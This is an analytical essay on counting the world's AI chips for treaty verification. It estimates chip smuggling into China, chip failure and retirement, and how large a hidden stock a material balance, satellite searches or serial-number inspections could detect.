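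Until enough pairs exist, experts could set provisional values, as the IAEA does for new instruments. Epoch AI's typical interval has a standard deviation of about 21%, which could be a starting point for a single chip and quarter. The Trainium2 error was nearly three times that, so a provisional value for estimates based on data centres would have to be considerably larger.

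## Chips that leave the records: smuggling, failure and retirement

Estimates of sales and component supply cover chips entering the world's stock. A chip balance must also account for removals, which companies rarely report. Chips leave the records when smugglers take them to places where no register lists them, or when owners scrap broken or outdated ones. Failure and retirement reduce the world total, while smuggling affects only the balances of individual countries. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China, for example, leave out smuggled chips.

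### Two routes to one estimate

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, because US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

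A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, and Epoch AI estimates the flow at both points. At the first, it adds up known cases of chips leaving the supply chain and scales the total up to account for undiscovered cases. At the second, it multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

### Diversion and the share detected

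The known cases come from indictments and press investigations and total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them account for 89% of the computing capacity. The larger, at 141,000 H100e, concerns the US server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China. Supermicro's co-founder, whom prosecutors call the mastermind, has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). The other case, at 111,000 H100e, is the gap between what the cloud company Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites.

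Some of these chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers there, though it also alleges that most of them went. Epoch AI therefore lets the Supermicro figure vary between half and all of the $2.5 billion, and the Megaspeed figure between zero and 50,000 chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, with a median accuracy of 80%. The calculation is then

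smuggled capacity = alleged capacity × share that reached China × accuracy of reports / share detected

The first three terms multiply to about 153,000 H100e at the midpoints of the two case ranges. The total is 190,000 H100e if investigators detect 80% of diversion, 610,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of about 25% draws on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender once can expose earlier shipments.

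Epoch AI gives the 90% range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The note's median of 24.5% is the geometric midpoint of 10% and 60%, so it fits the narrower range, but the published results fit the wider one. The table shows a rough reconstruction, which assumes that all values within each of the two case ranges are equally likely and that the detection rate is log-normal.

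| Detection rate | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 60% | 620,000 H100e | 230,000 to 1.7 million |
| 10% to 80% | 540,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Published diversion estimate | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |

The model therefore probably uses a detection rate of 10% to 80%, though this reconstruction is too simple to prove it. With that range, the detection rate accounts for about 88% of the variance in the estimate on a logarithmic scale, so better information about individual cases would barely narrow the estimate.

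Investigators could measure the rate if they had two independent lists of smuggled chips with serial numbers. If a quarter of the chips on a list from Chinese resellers also appeared on a list from diversion cases, investigators would have detected about a quarter of diversion. The existing evidence is too vague for this. The Financial Times reported sales of more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in China between April and July 2025, many of them in Supermicro servers, but Epoch AI cannot tell how many of those servers also appear in the indictment.

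### Resale and the common shock

The resale estimate starts from figures in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Journalists had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips in 2024. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be half or double that, and used a 90% interval of 38 to 150. They estimated that sellers each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 75 sellers and about 1,560 chips each, which gives 118,000 chips a year.

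The uncertainty in that total depends on how far the sellers' volumes vary together. If 204 to 12,000 is a 95% interval for one seller and the 75 sellers vary independently, their differences largely cancel, and the total has a relative standard deviation of 16%. If all 75 sell the same unknown volume, the relative standard deviation is about 140%. Epoch AI considers the first result unrealistically narrow and the second unrealistically wide. Its model combines independent variation for each seller, like a scale's random error, with a market-wide factor, like a scale's systematic error.

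The same problem arises when the model divides a year into parts. Epoch AI splits 2025 into the months before, during and after the United States banned sales of the H20, because one seller reportedly moved almost $400 million of chips during the ban. If each of the three parts had equal sales and a standard deviation of 50%, independent draws would reduce the standard deviation for the year to 29%, even though dividing the year adds no information about the market.

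Epoch AI therefore multiplies all three parts of its 2025 estimate by one random factor, the common shock. The factor's logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, so in 90% of draws the factor lies between 0.44 and 2.3. Epoch AI chose this size to make the 2025 estimate as uncertain, on a logarithmic scale, as the 2024 estimate, which the model draws as a single number. The shock removes the false precision, but its size isn't based on data about how the market varies.

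Finally, Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, and scales the result up to include the rest. The resale route gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### A skewed error

Epoch AI's combined estimate is a weighted average of draws from the two routes, with more weight on diversion. Its interval is lopsided: the upper end is 940,000 H100e above the median and the lower end only 370,000 below it. A log-normal distribution suits an error of this shape. If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm,

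s = ln(1,600,000 / 290,000) / 3.29 = 0.52

mean = median × e^(s²/2) = 755,000 H100e

standard deviation = mean × √(e^(s²) − 1) = 420,000 H100e

This standard deviation is correct for adding variances, whatever the shape of the distribution, but it is a poor guide to probabilities. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give a 4% chance that smuggling was negative. It would also give a 13% chance that smuggling was below 290,000 H100e, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5%.

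The upper tail matters more for an alarm. For a 1% false alarm rate, the normal distribution would put the threshold at 1.73 million H100e, while the log-normal puts it at 2.21 million. An accountant who used the lower threshold would get false alarms about 3% of the time. The balance should also include the mean of 755,000 H100e rather than the median, because the usual test assumes that errors average zero. Using the median would leave an average error of 95,000 H100e.

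The 420,000 also depends on how much error the two routes share. A blend of 60% diversion and 40% resale, with independent errors, would have a standard deviation of about 410,000 H100e, close to the published result. If the errors were fully shared, it would be about 580,000. The routes probably share some error, because both rely on press reports and could miss a company that arranges its own smuggling from start to finish.

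### Two other estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the estimate to 2025. The table gives medians and 90% intervals in H100e. The first row uses Epoch AI's conversion, which accounts for the older A100s among the chips.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | | |
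| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk took the 140,000 chips from Grunewald and Fist and counted each as one H100e, which is too high if a third of them were A100s. It calculated its interval for both years together by adding the lower ends of the two yearly intervals and adding their upper ends. This is correct only if the errors in the two years are fully shared.

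The three estimates overlap, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement only weakly supports any of them. Epoch AI's resale route reuses the 2024 figures for sellers and sales, and ChinaTalk's total includes the 2024 result. For 2025, both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk use the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case. News of that case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

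Much of the remaining difference comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI's count for 2025 is 280,000 chips, 30% more than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their computing capacity is 54% higher because it assumes about half were Blackwells.

### Customs data and official findings

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His testimony makes it hard to argue that no chips are smuggled, but it does not show how many are.

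Most of the newly documented cases are small. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) describes the seizure of 72 servers that the sender had declared as computer components. At eight chips per server, that is fewer than 600 chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or about half of one per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says this is almost certainly an undercount, because it includes only chips that the documents name explicitly.

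Trade statistics cover much larger sums and provide a kind of paired data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, because exporters have a strong reason to hide the chips, while importers have little reason to, since selling them is legal in China.

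The missing $3.2 billion would correspond to about 180,000 H100e at the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing capacity. An accountant could not simply add this to the known cases, because some of the same servers may appear in both. Some of the servers may also have held no AI chips, and two countries' trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as how each records goods that only pass through a port.

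### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, provides a small example of a chip balance. Epoch AI quotes press reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

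The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Thairath Online, and the way such records work suggests several explanations besides diversion:

- Some chips may have been in storage, awaiting installation, when Nvidia made its count.
- A chip that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in the import records twice.
- Megaspeed may have legally sold chips to other companies, or kept them at sites outside Nvidia's count.

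For storage to be the only explanation, 50,000 chips would have to be in storage. More than half the imports were Blackwells, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2024, so at least 68,000 chips arrived within about a year. At that average pace, 50,000 chips would take almost nine months to arrive, although a few large shipments just before the count could also have delivered them. Comparing serial numbers could test all three explanations.

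The replies so far do not explain where the other 50,000 chips went. Crypto News Navigator cites a spokesperson who described Megaspeed's services as permitted cloud activity, and renting chips outside China to Chinese customers is indeed legal. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia earlier said it had found no evidence of diversion. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang later said that Nvidia still had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was investigating, after the company blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating.

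If inspectors had a register of serial numbers, they would not need to count every chip. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposes such a register, with random inspections. If N chips are missing from a stock of S, the number of inspections needed to find at least one missing chip with probability p is

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of 1 million chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 229 chips chosen at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 50,000 of 136,000 are missing, asking to see five gives about the same chance. But the inspector may be told that a requested chip has broken down.

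### Failure and retirement

In 2023, CNAS found no public failure rates for export-controlled AI chips in intensive use, so it extrapolated from older hardware. In Titan, a US supercomputer, the average time between hardware failures was about three years per chip, which corresponds to an annual failure rate of 28%. That time was roughly a fifth of what the manufacturer's specification implied. The A100's specification implies an annual failure rate of 0.92%, which would rise to about 5% if its time between failures fell short by the same factor. This is a guess about one model, and later chips may behave differently. Not every failure is a removal, because the owner may repair the chip or receive a replacement.

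If a fraction f of chips fails permanently each year, the fraction left after t years is (1 − f)^t. A small error in f therefore compounds as the chips age.

| Age of chips | Left at 0.92% a year | Left at 5% a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.1% | 95.0% | 4 points |
| 3 years | 97.3% | 85.7% | 12 points |
| 5 years | 95.5% | 77.4% | 18 points |

Owners also retire working chips when newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at "likely between 3-6 years". Whether chips last three years or six has made little difference so far, because most are young. At the end of 2025, nearly all the chips more than three years old in Epoch's Nvidia count were A100s. Even all the A100s and A800s sold since 2022 make up about 2% of the 13.6 million H100e.

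The choice will matter much more if sales stop growing, as they might under an agreement that limits chip production. Suppose sales of computing capacity have always grown 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate, and then stay level.

| Years of level sales | Share of all capacity sold that is over 3 years old | Share that is over 6 years old | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.4% | 6 points |
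| 3 | 27% | 2% | 25 points |
| 6 | 58% | 15% | 42 points |

After six years of level sales, 42% of all the capacity sold would still be in use if chips had a three-year life, and 85% if they had a six-year life. The estimated stock would therefore differ by a factor of two, even if the sales figures were perfect. The error is systematic because one assumed lifetime applies to every chip.

Smuggled chips may wear out sooner than others. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service them, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could. Neither its estimate of China's computing capacity nor Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100e were smuggled in subtracts chips that have failed. If 5% of the smuggled chips failed each year without replacement, about 4% of their capacity would be lost by the end of 2025, and about 18% by the end of 2028. The first loss is trivial compared with a standard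 deviation of 420,000 H100e, but the second is more than a quarter of it.

An owner could also use failure as a cover for diversion. If 5% of chips failed each year, a stock of 1 million would produce 50,000 failures. An owner who added one false report for every ten real ones could divert 5,000 working chips a year, and an inspector who knew the failure rate only roughly would not notice. The register that CNAS proposes would require owners to report chips they resell, lose or destroy. To rule out false reports, inspectors would also need to see the broken chips and check their serial numbers.

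## An error budget for the world's stock of AI chips

The errors in production, smuggling and retirement can now go into a single chip balance. For the whole world,

MUF = opening stock + chips made − chips retired or destroyed − declared closing stock

The declared closing stock is what owners tell inspectors they hold. A positive MUF therefore represents chips that someone made and nobody declares. The balance for one country has four more terms:

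MUF = opening stock + chips made + legal imports + smuggled imports − legal exports − smuggled exports − chips retired or destroyed − declared closing stock

Adding up all the national balances cancels the four extra terms, because every chip that leaves one country enters another. The only exception is a chip in transit on the closing date, which neither country holds, so the world's closing stock needs a line for shipments under way.

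The first balance under an agreement should start from zero and include every chip ever made. If it started from the stocks that governments declared on signing, chips hidden before that date would be missing from both the opening and closing stocks, so no later MUF would reveal them.

### The 4.5 million untraced

The best-known figures for such a balance come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million trace to a named company. The remaining 4.5 million or so consist of 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belonging to other owners.

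Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures in chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100e. The Chinese figure fits only H100e, because in Epoch AI's model output from January 2026, Huawei's chips and the Nvidia models made for China come to about 3.0 million physical chips but only 1.1 million H100e. The world total fits either unit, because the average chip has roughly the capacity of one H100. The same output adds up to 20.7 million physical chips, or 18.1 million H100e, sold by about October 2025. A total in H100e also agrees with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The stock has grown a great deal since then.

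The untraced 4.5 million are not MUF. For *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind the figures, Epoch AI estimates total sales, divides them among large owners, and assigns whatever is left to "Other". The balance therefore always closes, as it would at a plant that calculated its waste by subtraction. A real closing stock would require declarations from the world's chip owners, which nobody has yet collected.

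Most of the "Other" chips probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, firms that buy their own hardware, national laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States, which made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. The category probably also contains most of the chips smuggled to China, because Nvidia first sold them to buyers elsewhere. At the central estimate of 660,000 H100e, they would make up about a fifth of the category's 3.36 million.

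Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it is a guess, and a hidden cluster could exceed it in two ways. If Epoch AI has underestimated production, the extra chips are not among the 4.5 million. Chips traced to an owner may also be in an unknown place, because Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the stock, or 3 million H100e.

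### Illustration 1: outside estimates only

Suppose that one owner hides some of its chips, all other owners declare theirs exactly, and inspectors can compare the declarations only with outside estimates of production and retirement. The stock is 20 million H100e. The production estimate has a systematic error of 8%, close to the error in Epoch AI's Nvidia prices and to the gap between Epoch AI's Hopper estimate and Nvidia's own count. If every chip shares this error, it comes to 1.6 million H100e.

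The error in retirements is 0.6 million, or 3% of the stock. At recent sales growth, a lifetime of three to six years and an annual failure rate of 0.92% to 5% would justify about 0.45 million. The rest is an allowance for how little anyone knows about failures in these chips. The two errors are independent, so

sigma-MUF = √(1.6² + 0.6²) = 1.7 million H100e

With a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm threshold is 2.8 million chips. A hidden stock must reach 5.6 million chips, or 28% of the total, for the balance to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

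| Hidden stock | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 5.6% |
| 660,000 H100e (central estimate for smuggling) | 10% |
| 1 million H100e | 15% |
| 3 million H100e | 54% |
| 4.5 million H100e (everything untraced) | 84% |
| 5.6 million H100e | 95% |

The balance is nearly useless for detecting a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, since it would raise an alarm 5% of the time even if nobody had hidden any.

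Production error accounts for 88% of the variance. Halving it would reduce the detectable stock to 3.3 million, while eliminating the retirement error would reduce the stock only to 5.3 million. The assumption that all makers share the production error is pessimistic, because Epoch AI uses different methods for Nvidia and Google. If each maker's estimate had an independent 8% error, sigma-MUF would be about 1.3 million and the detectable stock 4.2 million. The improvement is modest because Nvidia made about two-thirds of the capacity.

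This budget also assumes that the parties agree on what to count. Epoch AI estimates that, of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. If owners declared only running chips, the MUF would be at least 4 million H100e, well above the alarm threshold. Declarations must therefore include chips in crates and at server factories.

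The retirement error would grow under an agreement that capped production. After six years of level sales, assuming that chips last six years rather than three raises the estimated stock by 42% of all the capacity ever sold. If that range is treated as a 90% interval, its standard deviation is 13%, larger than the 8% production error. The parties would need a system for recording retirements in place before the chips grew old.

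### Illustration 2: audited shipments

Chipmakers have to keep records of what they ship to bill for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors audit those records back to the first AI chips and reduce the production error to 0.2%, or 40,000 H100e. They also require evidence for retirements, which halves the retirement error to 0.3 million H100e. Owners' declarations, which the first illustration took as exact, now have an unintentional error of 1%, or 0.2 million H100e.

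| Source of error | Outside estimates only | Audited shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1.6 million | 0.04 million |
| Retirement | 0.6 million | 0.3 million |
| Owners' declarations | taken as zero | 0.2 million |
| Sigma-MUF | 1.7 million | 0.36 million |
| Hidden stock detected 95% of the time | 5.6 million | 1.2 million |

Production now contributes about 1% of the variance, retirement 68% and the declarations 30%, so further auditing of the chipmakers would barely reduce the total. If inspectors had audited shipments but left the retirement error at 0.6 million, the detectable stock would be 2.1 million.

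An honest declaration can be wrong because many companies use chips that belong to someone else. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e that belongs to the AI company xAI. If both companies declared those chips, the closing stock would be 300,000 H100e too high, and another owner could hide that many without the MUF showing a loss. If neither declared them, the MUF would show 300,000 H100e as missing even though the chips were still in the data centre. Epoch AI avoids the problem by assigning rented chips to the cloud company, and a treaty could adopt the same rule. Jointly owned data centres would need a rule too. An ambiguous rule causes a systematic error, because companies that misread it the same way all shift the total in the same direction.

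The conversion to H100e matters less here than in the outside estimates. As long as the accountant uses the same factor for each model when a chip leaves the factory and when its owner declares it, an error in the factor cancels for every declared chip. The error affects only the H100e total for missing chips.

### Illustration 3: one country

A balance for China has to include smuggled imports. Suppose legal purchases and domestic production come to 1.1 million H100e with an error of 20%, or 0.22 million, since analysts disagree widely about Huawei's output. Smuggling adds a mean of 0.755 million with a standard deviation of 0.42 million, and retirements add an error of 0.06 million. Then

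sigma-MUF = √(0.22² + 0.42² + 0.06²) = 0.48 million H100e

Smuggling makes up 77% of the variance. The detectable stock is 1.6 million, more than four-fifths of the country's estimated stock. The smuggling error is skewed, so the usual factor of 3.29 is only approximate. For smuggling alone, the factor gives 1.4 million, close to the 1.3 million given by the width of the published 90% interval.

China's sigma-MUF is smaller than the world's 1.7 million because its stock is smaller. Auditing the chipmakers would reverse the order. The world's sigma-MUF would fall to 0.36 million, but China's would stay above 0.42 million because an audit of sales does not show where a diverted chip ended up. Inspectors might then know that chips were missing but not which country had them.

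Published ownership figures are also a poor substitute for a national closing stock. Epoch AI's China category covers companies based there, wherever their chips are. Epoch AI also notes that US cloud companies often build data centres abroad. An agreement between governments would need to count chips by location, because a government can usually admit inspectors only to sites on its own territory.

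### The precision a treaty would need

Detecting 100,000 hidden H100e 95% of the time requires a sigma-MUF of at most 100,000/3.29, or about 30,400, which is 0.15% of a stock of 20.2 million. Good nuclear assays reach this precision; the IAEA's target for the systematic error in titrating plutonium is also 0.15%. But in a chip balance, the 0.15% has to cover the errors in production, retirement and declarations combined. Sigma-MUF is 56 times this limit in the first illustration and 12 times in the second.

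Some proposed limits are much lower than 100,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The treaty would also ban groups of chips with more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits on cluster speed from two other 2025 proposals, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The table converts these to H100e at the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The last column assumes the chips work together at half their rated speed.

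| Size of limit | Where it appears | Sigma-MUF needed to detect a hidden stock of this size | Share of 20.2 million | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Aguirre, prohibited above this | 30,400 | 0.15% | 5.6 hours |
| 10,000 H100e | Miotti and colleagues, prohibited above this | 3,040 | 0.015% | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 H100e | Aguirre, licence needed above this | 304 | 0.0015% | 23 days |
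| 100 H100e | Miotti and colleagues, licence needed above this | 30 | 0.00015% | 234 days |
| 16 H100e | Scher and colleagues, monitored above this | 5 | 0.00002% | 4 years |

No balance of the world's stock could detect a single cluster of 16 H100e. Scher and colleagues chose that limit so that a forbidden training run on unmonitored chips would be too slow to be practical. The table's figure of four years supports this reasoning for a new model. But their limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³ operations, and 16 H100e could reach it in about five months.

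Their limit also complicates the balance, because owners may lawfully keep smaller groups of chips outside monitoring. If these groups held 1% of the world's stock, they would contain 202,000 H100e, about twice the hidden stock of 100,000 that the balance is meant to detect. The accountant would have to estimate the number of these chips and add the estimate's error to the budget, or the parties would have to register small groups without monitoring them.

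Under the definition, a group of chips also exceeds the limit if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Five B300s have about 12.6 H100e of computing capacity, but their 1,440 gigabytes of memory put them over the limit. A balance in H100e alone would therefore not show which groups needed monitoring.

Measurements must also become more precise as the stock grows. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and if it tripled again to 60 million, finding 100,000 hidden H100e would take a sigma-MUF of 0.05%. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability about threefold a year. If the limit on hidden chips fell at that rate while the stock tripled, the required sigma-MUF, as a percentage of the stock, would shrink ninefold in a year. Their draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as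 well as the number of chips outside monitoring.

### Searching for buildings as well as missing chips

Unlike a balance, which depends on the total number of hidden chips, a satellite search depends on how many are in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot an undisguised data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e. Such a data centre needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100e the cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit into a 12-metre container. In a test, one image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

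This makes the 5.6 million H100e in the first illustration less alarming. A stock that large would fill 560 data centres of 10,000 H100e each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so hiding another 560 would be extremely hard. Satellites would probably reveal such a stock long before the balance did, unless the owner kept the chips in storage, where they need no power or cooling.

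Satellites help much less in finding 100,000 hidden H100e. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, and twenty such sites would each be too small for satellites to detect reliably. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding each site by any means, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one, compared with a 5.6% chance of detection from the balance in the first illustration. But the 10% is invented, and the chances would not be independent if a state hid all its sites in the same way.

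### Why a deeper cut needs a better count

Some agreements might require governments to give up chips as well as declare them. The larger the cut, the more an uncounted 5% of the stock would matter. Suppose a country has 20 million H100e, hides 1 million and declares 19 million, and the agreement removes a fixed share of the declared stock.

| Agreed cut | Intended remainder | Actual remainder | Excess |
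|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 20 million | 0% |
| 50% | 10 million | 10.5 million | 5% |
| 90% | 2 million | 2.9 million | 45% |
| 99% | 0.2 million | 1.19 million | 495% |

If a country hides a fraction u of its chips and cuts the rest by a fraction c, its remaining stock exceeds that of a rival that started with the same number and made the same cut honestly by a fraction uc/(1 − c). If the country hides 5% of its chips and the cut is 90%, it ends up with 45% more chips than the rival, and about a third of its remaining chips are hidden. A small error in the count could therefore be acceptable for a freeze but unacceptable for a 90% cut.

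Even knowing the stock to within 5% might not be enough for the deeper cut. If 5% meant a 90% interval of 19 to 21 million, the balance would reliably detect a hidden stock only if it were at least 2 million, as much as the country was supposed to keep in total.

How much the percentage matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If two governments want to keep their computing capacity roughly equal, a hidden 5% makes little difference until they make deep cuts to their stocks. If they want to prevent any large secret training run, 1 million hidden H100e are dangerous even without cuts. Scher and colleagues take the second view and argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They therefore reject the suggestion that governments could ignore existing chips because new production will soon outnumber them. New production would reduce the old chips' share of the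 total without reducing their number.

### Can inspectors simply count the chips?

A theory of measurement error can apply to AI chips even though they are discrete objects with serial numbers, which an inspector can count without a scale or a chemical assay.

For a single data centre with a complete register, the MUF should be exactly zero, as it is for sealed nuclear items. One missing serial number is a discrepancy to investigate, however large the stock, and should not be dismissed as falling within sigma-MUF.

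The objection does not apply to the figures available now, because nobody obtained them by counting. If the declared stock were 19 million, an accountant who treated the 20.2 million as an exact count would conclude that someone had hidden 1.2 million H100e. But with a sigma-MUF of 1.7 million, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if nothing were hidden.

Even a real count would have errors, mainly from missing whole sites or counting them twice rather than from miscounting individual chips. If inspectors checked 20 million chips and made an independent mistake on one in a thousand, equally likely to skip the chip or count it twice, the total would have a standard deviation of only 141 chips. A forgotten warehouse or a data centre declared by two companies could add an error of thousands at once. Matching serial numbers would expose a double declaration,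 and would also give inspectors a list of particular chips to look for instead of only a total for the MUF.

Such a list would omit any chips that a maker left out of its register, and might omit those sold before registration began. The parties would still need to estimate production of those chips, and the estimates would have errors. A serial number also doesn't prove that a chip works, so inspectors would have to test a sample to check that no one had substituted dead chips for working ones.

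### Can error theory deal with lies?

The error from deliberately false declarations does not average zero, because a government that hides chips will always understate its stock. It can also choose how many to hide after working out what inspectors could detect.

The theory already covers simple omissions, because the test treats a hidden stock of chips like a theft from a nuclear plant. Sigma-MUF therefore has to include only honest errors.

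The objection is much stronger when the government also falsifies another term. If it hides 1 million H100e and reports an extra 1 million as scrapped, the MUF does not change, and the chance of an alarm falls to the false alarm rate, however small sigma-MUF is. Understating domestic production by the same amount would have the same effect. More precise measurement cannot solve this, because the calculation depends on truthful records of production and retirement.

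Inspectors can test those records directly. Suppose a government reports 1 million scrapped chips, of which 100,000 are in use elsewhere. If inspectors choose 29 serial numbers at random and ask to see the remains, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip that the government cannot produce. If only 10,000 of the reports are false, they need 299 serial numbers for the same chance. Detecting the 100,000 chips through the balance would take a sigma-MUF of 0.15%. Sampling works only if owners must keep broken chips until inspectors have had a chance to see them.

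Scher and Thiergart also suggest cameras at declared data centres. Chips could eventually report their own location, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reports. All of these methods protect chips that inspectors already know about.

Undeclared chips are harder to account for, and the parties may not trust each other's production records either. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. If China rejected an audit of American chipmakers, it would again have to rely on outside estimates, with a sigma-MUF of 1.7 million. Those estimates could still expose a large lie. With a production error of 1.6 million, a chipmakers' total more than 2.6 million below the outside estimate would be suspicious at the 5% level. To catch smaller lies, Scher and colleagues' draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers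 and short-notice inspections of suspected sites.
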